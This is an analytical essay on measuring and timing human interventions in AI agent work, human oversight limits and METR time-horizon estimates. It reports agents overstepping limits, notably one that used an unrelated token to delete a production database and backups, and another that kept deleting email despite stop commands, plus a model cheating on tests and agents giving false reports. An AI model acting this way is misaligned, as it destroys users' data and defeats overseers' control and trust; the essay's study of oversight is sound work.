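These results are hard to average, first because they use different denominators. Suppose a session has four turns and forty agent actions, and the user interrupts one turn and corrects the result of another. That is two interventions per session, or a rate of 50% per turn and 5% per action. If a study instead counts the share of sessions with at least one intervention, the figure for this session is 100%. All four figures are correct, but averaging them would produce a meaningless number.

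A log captures every interruption, but it usually misses users who read along and decide to let the agent continue, or who repair the code in another program. Anthropic's logs also cannot show which difficulty a user considered the most serious. People can report these things from memory, but they recall dramatic problems more readily than routine ones, and *Atria Dawn* could not have measured a rate per action from its interviews alone.

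The tasks people gave agents changed while researchers were counting interventions. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had given the company's agent at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. That share had grown faster since December 2025 than the shares for shorter tasks. If people give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the number of interventions per task can stay the same or rise.

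A single intervention can also direct more work than before. In *Atria Dawn*, which tracked 22 participants, a prompt from the median participant led to 11.0 agent actions in early August 2026 and 28.5 four weeks later. According to the paper, people still made most of the final decisions and each decision now affected a longer chain of actions, so the increase should not be read as growing autonomy.

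Most of these organizations measured their own products, and they have reasons to want either result, since few interventions suggest a capable agent and steady human involvement suggests a safe one. Zafin markets its system as both. Anthropic and OpenAI also relied on AI models to interpret many of the sessions, which outsiders can't reread for privacy reasons. Sessions that outsiders can inspect, such as those in *SWE-chat*, are therefore a valuable check. The interruption rate of 3.5% to 5.2% in *SWE-chat* is close to what Anthropic found for new users and below what it found for experienced ones.

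## When an intervention is needed

An intervention is needed if the outcome would have been worse without it, by enough to justify the effort of helping. Usage logs show how often people intervene, but not how often they needed to. Suppose a user sees an agent make its third failed edit to auth.ts and tells it to check the clock in another file, and the tests then pass. The intervention wasn't needed if the agent was about to open that file anyway.

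In symbols,

value of an intervention = outcome with it − outcome without it − cost of the help,

and the intervention was needed if the value is positive. Nobody can observe both outcomes for a single run, because the user either sent the message or didn't. Researchers therefore have to compare groups of similar runs, or continue one run from a saved point both with and without help.

A particular intervention may not help a stuck agent. If the user blames the wrong file for the problem, for example, the agent is no better off.

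### Why counts mislead

A count of interventions includes some that weren't needed because the run would have succeeded anyway, and reading the trajectory afterward doesn't reliably identify which ones. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators used the same rubric to mark where someone should have stepped in. They agreed only slightly more often than chance, and not at all on what kind of intervention to make. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark the points in programming trajectories where stepping in would have helped, and human reviewers rejected 25.3% of its proposals. Even the accepted labels are educated guesses, because each trajectory shows only one of the ways the run could have continued.

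A count of interventions also leaves out agents that needed help and got none. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) simulated an overseer who could watch only some of the runs. In three sets of 200 runs, the overseer stepped in 67, 65 and 72 times, but 91, 86 and 95 runs went wrong, so about a quarter of the failures got no intervention.

People also miss failures in work they are checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents whose work could contain silent defects, which cause no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but when they missed a defect, they had not produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed it. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others.

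### Runs with and without a human idea

An experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) comes closer to the comparison the definition requires. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For up to 48 hours, the agents read a survey of the literature, proposed training methods, tried them out and received a score for each.

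The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The team started 30 runs from one human idea each and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, using the same faults and models. Both groups ended with similar scores. Assigning different human ideas to five agents working together didn't help either.

By the definition above, these agents did not need a person to choose their starting point. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea at $150 an hour, so an idea could cost $1,200 and bring no measurable gain. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run.

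This does not mean that agents can do without human ideas. Chen and colleagues write that the comparison "does not test whether human ideas help", because both groups read the same literature, which is full of them. When the team removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, though the difference may be chance because there was only one run of each kind. The agents could also abandon the human idea after a fair try, so the two groups may have done much the same work. The averages could also be similar because the human ideas helped some runs and held others back.

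The agents also received the ideas at the start, before any of them was stuck. By then people had chosen the faults to work on, selected and validated the benchmarks, and written the rules against cheating, all decisions that agents tend to handle badly. The result fits *TasteVal*, where models did well on research with an agreed score. We can infer little from it about open-ended projects like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where the agents had no score to improve.

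*RSI-Master* (2026) tested human help in the middle of a run. An agent system was trying to improve a model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, when a human expert reviewed the experiments so far and advised it on what to try next. The guided continuation reached 26.67% within 1.65 hours, while the original run stayed at 23.33% until its 12-hour budget ran out. The contest has 30 questions, so the difference is one question in one pair of runs. The design is good, but researchers would have to repeat both continuations many times to learn whether the advice helped.

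### Supplying help during a task

*Magentic-UI* (2025), a report on a Microsoft system in which people and agents share web tasks, compared agents working alone with the same agents helped by a simulated user. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a second language model played the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, the agents alone got 30.3% right. They got 42.6% with a simulated user running on the stronger o4-mini, and 51.9% with one that ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for each question.

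The agents asked the informed user for help in only 10% of tasks, but the user also commented on their plans before work began and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agents had none. Those answers could account for much of the gain of 21.6 percentage points, so the help the agents asked for may be less valuable than it looks. The report calls its results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real users can step in whenever they like. But real users can also step in at the wrong moment, and unlike a simulated user, they have other work competing for their attention.

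The need for help is clearest when researchers design tasks to require it. For their benchmark of tasks with missing facts, Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models solved it at most 5% of the time with nobody to ask, and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when given all the facts. An agent that doesn't ask for help on such a task has missed an intervention it needed. The benchmark also penalizes needless questions, so an agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps scores only 14.5% on the combined measure.

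Help can also do damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents with and without a critic, a small model that predicted failure and then either undid the agent's last action or sent it a warning. They counted recoveries, where a task failed without the critic and succeeded with it, and disruptions, where the reverse happened. The arithmetic is the same as for self-correction, with recoveries in place of repaired answers and disruptions in place of spoiled ones. If *r* is the share of failing tasks that recover and *d* the share of successful ones that the critic disrupts, stepping in helps only if

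share of tasks that fail without the critic > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*).

The critic predicted failure well, rating a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. Yet on questions that require combining several facts, it cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the type of intervention. It did better with Qwen-3-8B on household tasks. In a pilot, the failure rate was 89%, the recovery rate about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%. The recovery and disruption rates put the threshold at 82%, below the failure rate, so the critic was expected to help. In the full test, it raised the success rate from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%.

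Some of these recoveries and disruptions must be luck. If an agent succeeds at random on half its attempts, running it again turns half of its failures into successes and half of its successes into failures. These changes cancel out in the overall success rate, so it is more reliable than the count of recoveries or disruptions. Also, the critic was a program with a stock response, and a person who understands the task may disrupt far fewer runs.

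*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 680,676 customer service chats from August 2024, during a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent on some of their chats, while 345 worked without it. When the agent handed over a problem beyond its abilities, the worker who took over generally preserved the quality of service. Takeovers worked less well when the customer was already upset, and workers then also put in less effort. Because Alibaba did not randomize when workers stepped in, upset customers may simply have had harder problems. Still, the results suggest that takeovers are less likely to succeed the longer they are delayed.

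### A rule for stepping in

A user who is watching an agent can't run the comparison first and has to rely on estimates. The user should step in when

chance the agent is stuck × chance the help works × loss avoided > cost of the user's attention.

Suppose the user thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the agent working on auth.ts is stuck, and a 0.8 chance that advice would rescue it if so. A failed run would cost the user 40 minutes. The expected saving is 0.3 × 0.8 × 40 = 9.6 minutes, so a 5-minute interruption is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the chance that the agent is stuck drops below 5 ÷ (0.8 × 40), or about 16%. (The agent's own rule for when to stop and ask, described earlier, weighs similar quantities.)

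The loss from a failed run and the cost of intervening have to be measured in the same units. If a failed run takes 40 minutes while the user does something else, the loss may be no more than the price of the tokens.

Vasudev and colleagues' results show that the rule also needs a term for the harm of interrupting an agent that was doing fine. If an interruption ruins such a run 10% of the time, the expected harm is 0.7 × 0.1 × 40 = 2.8 minutes. That reduces the saving to 6.8 minutes, which still justifies the interruption. At 20%, the saving falls to 4 minutes, which is too little to justify interrupting.

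Looking before interrupting may be better. If a one-minute look always reveals whether the agent is stuck, the user spends an average of 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 minutes and saves a net 7.1 minutes, compared with 4.6 for interrupting every time (ignoring any harm). But if the look catches only half of the stuck runs, the net saving drops to about 3 minutes. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* show that such misses can happen.

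### Steps that cannot be undone

The loss matters as much as the probability. The table applies the rule to four cases, each with a 5-minute check.

| Case | Chance of trouble | Chance the check works | Loss avoided | Expected saving | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that may be stuck on a repair | 30% | 80% | 40 minutes | 9.6 minutes | Yes |
| Agent that usually recovers by itself | 10% | 80% | 40 minutes | 3.2 minutes | No |
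| Agent about to delete stored data | 0.5% | 80% | 40 hours | 9.6 minutes | Yes |
| The same deletion with an inattentive reviewer | 0.5% | 40% | 40 hours | 4.8 minutes | No |

A one-in-200 chance of losing a 40-hour week's work justifies the same check as a 30% chance of losing 40 minutes, because the expected loss is 12 minutes in both cases. A check can therefore be justified even when the agent isn't stuck and nothing looks wrong.

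A deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, shows how large the loss can be. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, had an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, do a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live production database and its backups. Railway's interface asked for no confirmation. The whole incident took nine seconds, while Crane was watching at his computer.

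A loop detector or a step limit would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent did not repeat itself or run out of steps. Crane could not have interrupted it in time either. An intervention would have been useful earlier, when the credentials didn't match or when the agent was about to delete the volume. Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but the agent could still issue the delete command.

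An approval prompt might not have been enough either. Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in the staging and production environments, so a hurried user could have approved the deletion without realizing what it would destroy. Delaying the deletion protects the data even if a user approves it by mistake. According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, Railway already delayed deletions made through its website and command-line tool, but not those made through the older interface that the agent used. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and recovered the lost data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware (2026), though The Deep Dive reports that a three-month gap remained.

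*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, November 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into twelve kinds of failure, with some incidents in more than one. In 60 incidents, including the one at PocketOS, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. The agent was working with high autonomy in 54 of these. In another 152, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. A count of interventions would miss both groups. The team warns that its figures describe what journalists and others reported, not how common each failure is.

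A rule for when to step in only helps if the person can stop the agent. In 42 incidents, someone tried to stop the agent or take over and failed. In one, an agent began deleting a Meta employee's email and kept going despite her repeated commands to stop. It deleted more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and ended the program.

### Which warning signs deserve attention

Repeated actions are easy to detect, but many are harmless, so they are a better reason to check on the agent than to interrupt it. People seem to respond to a lack of progress more than to single mistakes. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of how automated controllers can learn from human takeovers, found that people took over after progress had leveled off or reversed, and that the quality of the latest action hardly predicted when they would. Waiting for progress to stall is sensible if the agent can still recover,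 but by then it may be too late. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. In half of them, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. The runs typically became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of failure came only around step 16.

Running out of budget is a similar kind of evidence. In tests of *Magentic-UI* on websites, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237 seconds. The timing data covered 464 successes and only 99 failures, so about 50 failed runs lasted longer than 237 seconds. If 15% of the successful runs, about 70, also lasted that long, an agent still running at that point was more likely to succeed than to fail. A time limit therefore works best when the user knows how long similar jobs usually take and how often they fail.

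Missing information is a stronger reason to involve a person, because more attempts by the agent won't produce a fact that only the user has. Zhao and colleagues applied this principle in a small model that checks each action before the harness runs it. The model lets the action through, sends the agent back with advice, or pauses for a person. It pauses only when the agent needs information, permission or a preference from the user. These checks raised task completion by up to 14% on a set of 50 software repairs and by up to 10% on tasks with missing details.

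A choice of goals is harder to assess, because no test can show that the agent has picked the wrong one. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific research, returns control to the scientist after each round of experiments, proposes several directions based on the results, and works alone again once the scientist has chosen. Fei and colleagues also treat a change of research goal as a separate kind of human intervention, along with conflicts that the system can't justify settling alone. Asking a person is a good use of their attention if a wrong choice would waste the whole next round. But the runs seeded with human ideas suggest that a person's choice of direction doesn't always help. The case for asking is strongest when people disagree about what would count as success, since the agent then has no score it could use to correct a bad choice.

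Irreversible steps justify a check even when the agent shows no sign of trouble. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including every email. That is too strict, because a mistake in a routine email usually does little harm, even though the email can't be unsent. *Magentic-UI* always requires approval for some actions, never requires it for others, such as scrolling, and has a language model judge the rest, such as clicking a button. Under the rule above, the decision should also depend on the size of the possible loss and whether the action affects other people.

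### Can people supervise well enough?

All of this assumes that a person who checks an agent's work is likely to catch mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents erodes that ability. Agents produce more text than anyone can read, and after many approval requests, people stop paying attention to what they are approving. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Over time, those who rarely do the work themselves lose the skill needed to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine improves.

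The argument is strongest on attention. Limited vigilance is a familiar problem with automated systems, and *Looks Fine to Me* found a related failure among people overseeing AI agents. The evidence for lasting harm to people's skills is weaker, because Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on early studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most work on overseeing AI uses artificial tasks or is purely conceptual.

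If the argument is right, each extra approval request makes reviewers less careful with the next one. In the table above, checking a deletion stops being worthwhile when the reviewer's chance of catching the error falls from 80% to 40%. A company that asks for approval of every harmless command could cause a drop that large, and its reviewers would then be more likely to miss a dangerous command.

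Mitchell and colleagues answer their own objection by arguing that companies can design oversight around human limits. An agent could present each finished logical unit of work for review as a whole, and ask for explicit confirmation only before consequential steps. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI. Anyone who benefits from approving the output shouldn't review it.

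They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The rule would then use a measured chance that a check works instead of a guess. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, that chance is closer to 0.6 than 0.8, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The expected saving in the auth.ts example then falls from 9.6 to 7.2 minutes, which is still enough to justify the interruption.

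Many of these measures have worked in other fields, but Mitchell and colleagues present them as proposals and call for tests with AI agents. They acknowledge that tracking how long reviewers spend on each decision is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike tools that slow them down to make them think. Until the measures are tested this way, the safest designs are those that still work when the reviewer is tired, such as a token that can't delete production data or a deletion that takes effect only after 48 hours.

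## What tests of autonomy measure

How closely people need to supervise an agent depends partly on what it can finish alone. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that an agent finishes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

### From human times to a horizon

METR first times people on each task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 2 hours, another takes 8 and a third gives up, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, because the failed attempt isn't counted. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates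 or times from quality checks of the task.

An agent then attempts each task six times. In each run it starts afresh and works until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Nobody answers its questions, points out an error or tells it that it is looping. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. METR's staff review runs that may have involved cheating, and also check whether the token budget was large enough.

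The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. METR (2026), in a March note on its modeling assumptions, gives a formula equivalent to

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*).

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours. METR chooses *h* and *β* separately for each agent so that the curve fits its results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

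80% horizon = *h* ÷ 4^(1/*β*).

With *h* = 16 hours and *β* = 1, the 80% horizon is 4 hours.

The horizon measures task difficulty by how long the task takes a person. An agent with a 16-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for 16 hours, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't show how long people leave agents alone in practice, since the median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's records lasted about 45 seconds. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors complained that readers confuse the horizon with the time an AI can work independently and overstate the measure's precision.

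A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has already tried. Agents are prone to loops in such work, and these loops shorten the measured time horizon when they make a run fail. But a failed run counts the same whether the agent looped for hours or stopped after five minutes with a false report.

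### Estimates in 2026

The table combines METR's published estimates with figures that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
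| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 11.3 hours or over 270 hours | – |

METR calculated both figures for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test, but scored the runs in which the model cheated more strictly for the lower one. They differ by a factor of about 24, far more than the gap between most neighboring models in the table. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers treated cheating.

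METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used for these models. Cotra explains that the set has few very long tasks, that the times humans need for those tasks are more often guesses, and that the best models already solve most of the set. The interval for Opus 4.6 contains the whole interval for Mythos Preview, so these figures alone don't show that the newer model is better.

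In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's estimates and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news summary that cites The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the length of the tasks the best models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most human times in the new task set are estimates, so "a work week" is a rough figure.

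The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. Only METR has the data to check this.

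A tenfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete can reflect a small or large gain in ability, depending on the starting length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with human time. A model therefore needs to improve much more to go from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks than from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks.

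### A constant failure rate

Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised will usually need better odds than 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate them. In his model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

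*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is again the 50% horizon. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, another version of the essay, compares this to radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. The reasoning is that a task consists of many steps and the agent can fail at any of them. As with an atom, the past makes no difference. An agent that has survived ten hours' worth of work is exactly as likely to survive the next hour as it was to survive the first.

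Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any level of reliability:

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × log₂(1 ÷ *p*).

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours finishes half of the jobs that take a person two working days. Its 80% horizon is 16 × 0.322 = 5.2 hours. Its 99% horizon is 16 × 0.0145 = 0.23 hours, so it would be 99% reliable only on jobs that take a person about 14 minutes or less.

METR's curve gives different answers for the same agent, as the next table shows.

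| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve, *β* = 1 | 4.0 hours | 10 minutes | 20% |
| METR's curve, *β* = 0.8 | 2.8 hours | 3 minutes | 25% |
| METR's curve, *β* = 0.6 | 1.6 hours | 27 seconds | 30% |

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), *β* is above 1 for only one of ten frontier models tested on METR's tasks from January 2026. For the other nine, METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a smaller fraction than Ord's model gives.

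The values in the 99% column depend mostly on which formula one picks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible by mistake, even a perfect agent will only just reach 99%.

### Do loops and recoveries fit?

An agent that repairs some of its errors can still have a constant failure rate per step, provided it recovers as well late in the task as it does early on. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent has a 5% chance of making an error at each one. If every error is fatal, it succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If it repairs four out of five errors, the chance of a fatal error falls to 1% per step, and it succeeds 82% of the time.

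When an agent loops, its chance of success depends on what it has already done. A failed edit in the context can make the next failure more likely, and the agent may take a hundred steps without any real chance of success. The horizon curve can't show when this happens, because it plots success against the time a person needs for the task, which is the same however many steps the agent takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

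In February 2026, Ord withdrew his assumption that agents fail at a constant rate during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026), he concludes that the failure rate falls as the task proceeds, so agents do better on very long tasks than his first model predicted. This would make sense if agents tend to fail early by misunderstanding the task, and those that get past the beginning are on the right track.

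Zhao objects that the horizon curve can't show that an agent's failure rate falls as it works, because the curve compares different tasks rather than the same task at several lengths. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks, which suit it badly, and 100 hours on the other half. Within each group, its failure rate is constant. Its average success is 75% on one-hour tasks, 52% on four-hour tasks and 47% on eight-hour tasks. Success drops steeply at first and then slowly, which looks like a falling failure rate, but this happens because the long tasks the agent still solves are the ones that suit it.

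Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, passing a four-hour task twice is as hard as passing an eight-hour task once, since both expose the agent to eight hours of risk. If the rate rises, two four-hour passes are easier, because the agent is more likely to fail in the second half of the eight-hour task than in a fresh four-hour run. If the rate falls, the two shorter passes are harder.

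Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no model for which the failure rate clearly fell. It appeared to rise for five of the strongest models in METR's older data, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, as one would expect if errors accumulate and loops become more likely during a run. But this result is fragile. In METR's newer data, most of the strongest models show the same pattern when all tasks are included, but none of the ten clearly does when only tasks with measured human times are used. A similar pattern would also appear if the difficulty of tasks for an AI grew faster than the time they take humans, even if the agent did not change during the run.

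*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also provides evidence for a rising rate. It measured reliability per step and found that performance could collapse within sixteen steps that the agent chose for itself. It also projects 42% success on 8-step tasks from an average reliability of 61% per step. But 0.61 to the eighth power is only about 2%, so the projection can't come from applying that average to every step. It may combine reliable and unreliable systems, which would again make it hard to tell how failure develops in any one of them.

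Zhao suggests a better test that would cut the same task off at several points, run each version many times and insert errors deliberately. Until someone does this on a large scale, a constant failure rate is a useful rule of thumb for the middle of the curve, but it is a poor basis for deciding when a particular agent needs help.

### The same task, six times

An agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. METR reports that GPT-5 fell in between. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

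Suppose it solves those mixed tasks half the time. The table compares it with an agent that has an even chance on everything.

| | Single run | All four runs succeed | At least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 6% | 94% |
| Results like GPT-5's | 50% | 35% | 65% |

A user with a reliable test could keep retrying the first agent until it succeeds. Retrying doesn't help with the one-third of tasks that the second agent never solves, so those tasks need human input. The average success rate doesn't show this difference, but six runs per task are enough to reveal much of it.

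METR's data as a whole look more like the second row. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who calculated that the task length at which four runs out of four succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would be four times shorter under Ord's constant rate. If the calculated ratio held for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the agent would pass four times out of four on half of the seven-hour tasks.

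Those ratios are averages over models, and some of the agreement between runs could come from shared faults in the test machines. The spread among tasks also affects the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and the 80% horizon differed by about a factor of ten depending on whether he calculated it for a typical task or for the average over all tasks. Someone who plans to delegate many varied jobs needs the average. The figure for a typical task is of little use for an unusually hard job.

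### Budgets, restarts and harnesses

A run that exhausts its budget counts as a failure, even if the agent was one step from the solution. Loops therefore lower scores both when the agent never recovers and when it recovers with too few steps left to finish. A larger budget could let some of these runs succeed.

If a larger budget raises an agent's success on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 55%, its horizon rises from 16 hours to about 21, assuming a slope of 0.8 and that the odds of success improve by the same factor at every task length. Changing the harness can have a much larger effect. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo found that one harness made 63 repairs out of 100 and another made 19, a gap that would change the horizon roughly twelvefold by the same calculation. METR tries several harnesses on a separate set of tasks before the main test and fixes failures that it considers spurious, but its result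 still applies to a model in a particular harness.

Agents used to gain much less from extra time than people did. In 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems with time limits of up to eight hours. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly overtook the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. The agents ran on older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so these results are not a guide to current models.

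More recent results are mixed. In September 2026, extra reasoning greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, but extra tokens barely helped Model E in the governments' joint testing exercise, probably because it often kept going after it had stopped making progress.

For the strongest models, a larger budget may not prevent most failures. In the chains of programming requests that Zeng and colleagues set in autumn 2026, few failures came close to the time limit. If more time had prevented all of those near the limit, the success rate would have risen from 35% to about 43%, and possibly somewhat further because later requests build on earlier ones. Most of the other failing agents needed a better check or a reason to continue.

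A tester can also spend the same budget on several fresh starts. Scoring the best of several runs requires a way to identify the best one, and benchmarks use hidden tests for that. A user without such a test would get the single-run success rate or have to read all the results.

### From clean tests to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with complete instructions and an automatic check. Most jobs aren't like that, and models do worse on them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met Epoch's standard for its employees.

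Faisal describes how the investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap using internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give about 5 and 11 hours, which is 33 and 41 times longer. The exact multiples mean little, because the comparison relies on adjusting OpenAI's data and extrapolating METR's, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways. The comparison is still a reason not to read a horizon as the length of job that an agent will finish in an ordinary office.

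Part of the gap may come from the ban on help. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI reported in November that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. A task presumably doesn't count if a researcher had to tell the agent even once where a dataset was stored, whereas METR's instructions would already have included the location. An unaided test of real work therefore groups tasks where the agent lacked one fact with tasks it couldn't do, although the first kind takes a minute of a person's time and the second may take a day.

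### Counting help instead of forbidding it

A test of what an agent could do when nobody is watching, for example because it is acting against its users' wishes, has to exclude human help. Unaided tests are also easier to repeat, because people differ in how much they notice and how well they explain. But most users want to know how much of their own time a job will take, and a test can measure that only if it allows help and records it.

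Some tests already let agents ask for help. *Magentic-UI* includes tests with a simulated user, and Trinh and colleagues gave models tasks with missing facts. They also tested the models with all the facts, so they could tell a lack of skill from a failure to ask.

Testers could report success at several levels of help, such as none, answers to the agent's questions, unrequested hints, and a person doing part of the work. The levels need fixed rules because a helpful engineer might give one agent the solution without realizing it. A simulated user who answers questions but never volunteers information gives every agent the same chance.

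Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. The first finishes 60 alone and fails the other 40 without warning, and a person spends 40 minutes finding and fixing each failure. The second finishes only 50 alone. On another 40, it asks a good question, which a person answers in 5 minutes, and then succeeds. It fails the last 10 in the same way as the first agent. People spend 1,600 minutes on the first agent and 600 on the second, but a test that allowed no human help would rank the first higher.

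Success rates don't show how often an agent recovers from trouble, such as a repeated failure or a broken test. A recovery rate would add this by measuring the share of troubled runs that still succeed. It has to be reported alongside how often trouble occurs. An agent that gets into trouble in 20% of runs and recovers from half of them fails 10% of the time, and so does one that gets into trouble in 50% and recovers from four-fifths. The second has the higher recovery rate, but it will use more of its budget on repairs and give a watching user many more false alarms.

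Evaluations of failed runs should count the damage done as well as the tokens and human time used. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A pass-or-fail test would give this run the same score as one in which the agent read files for 22 minutes and gave up.

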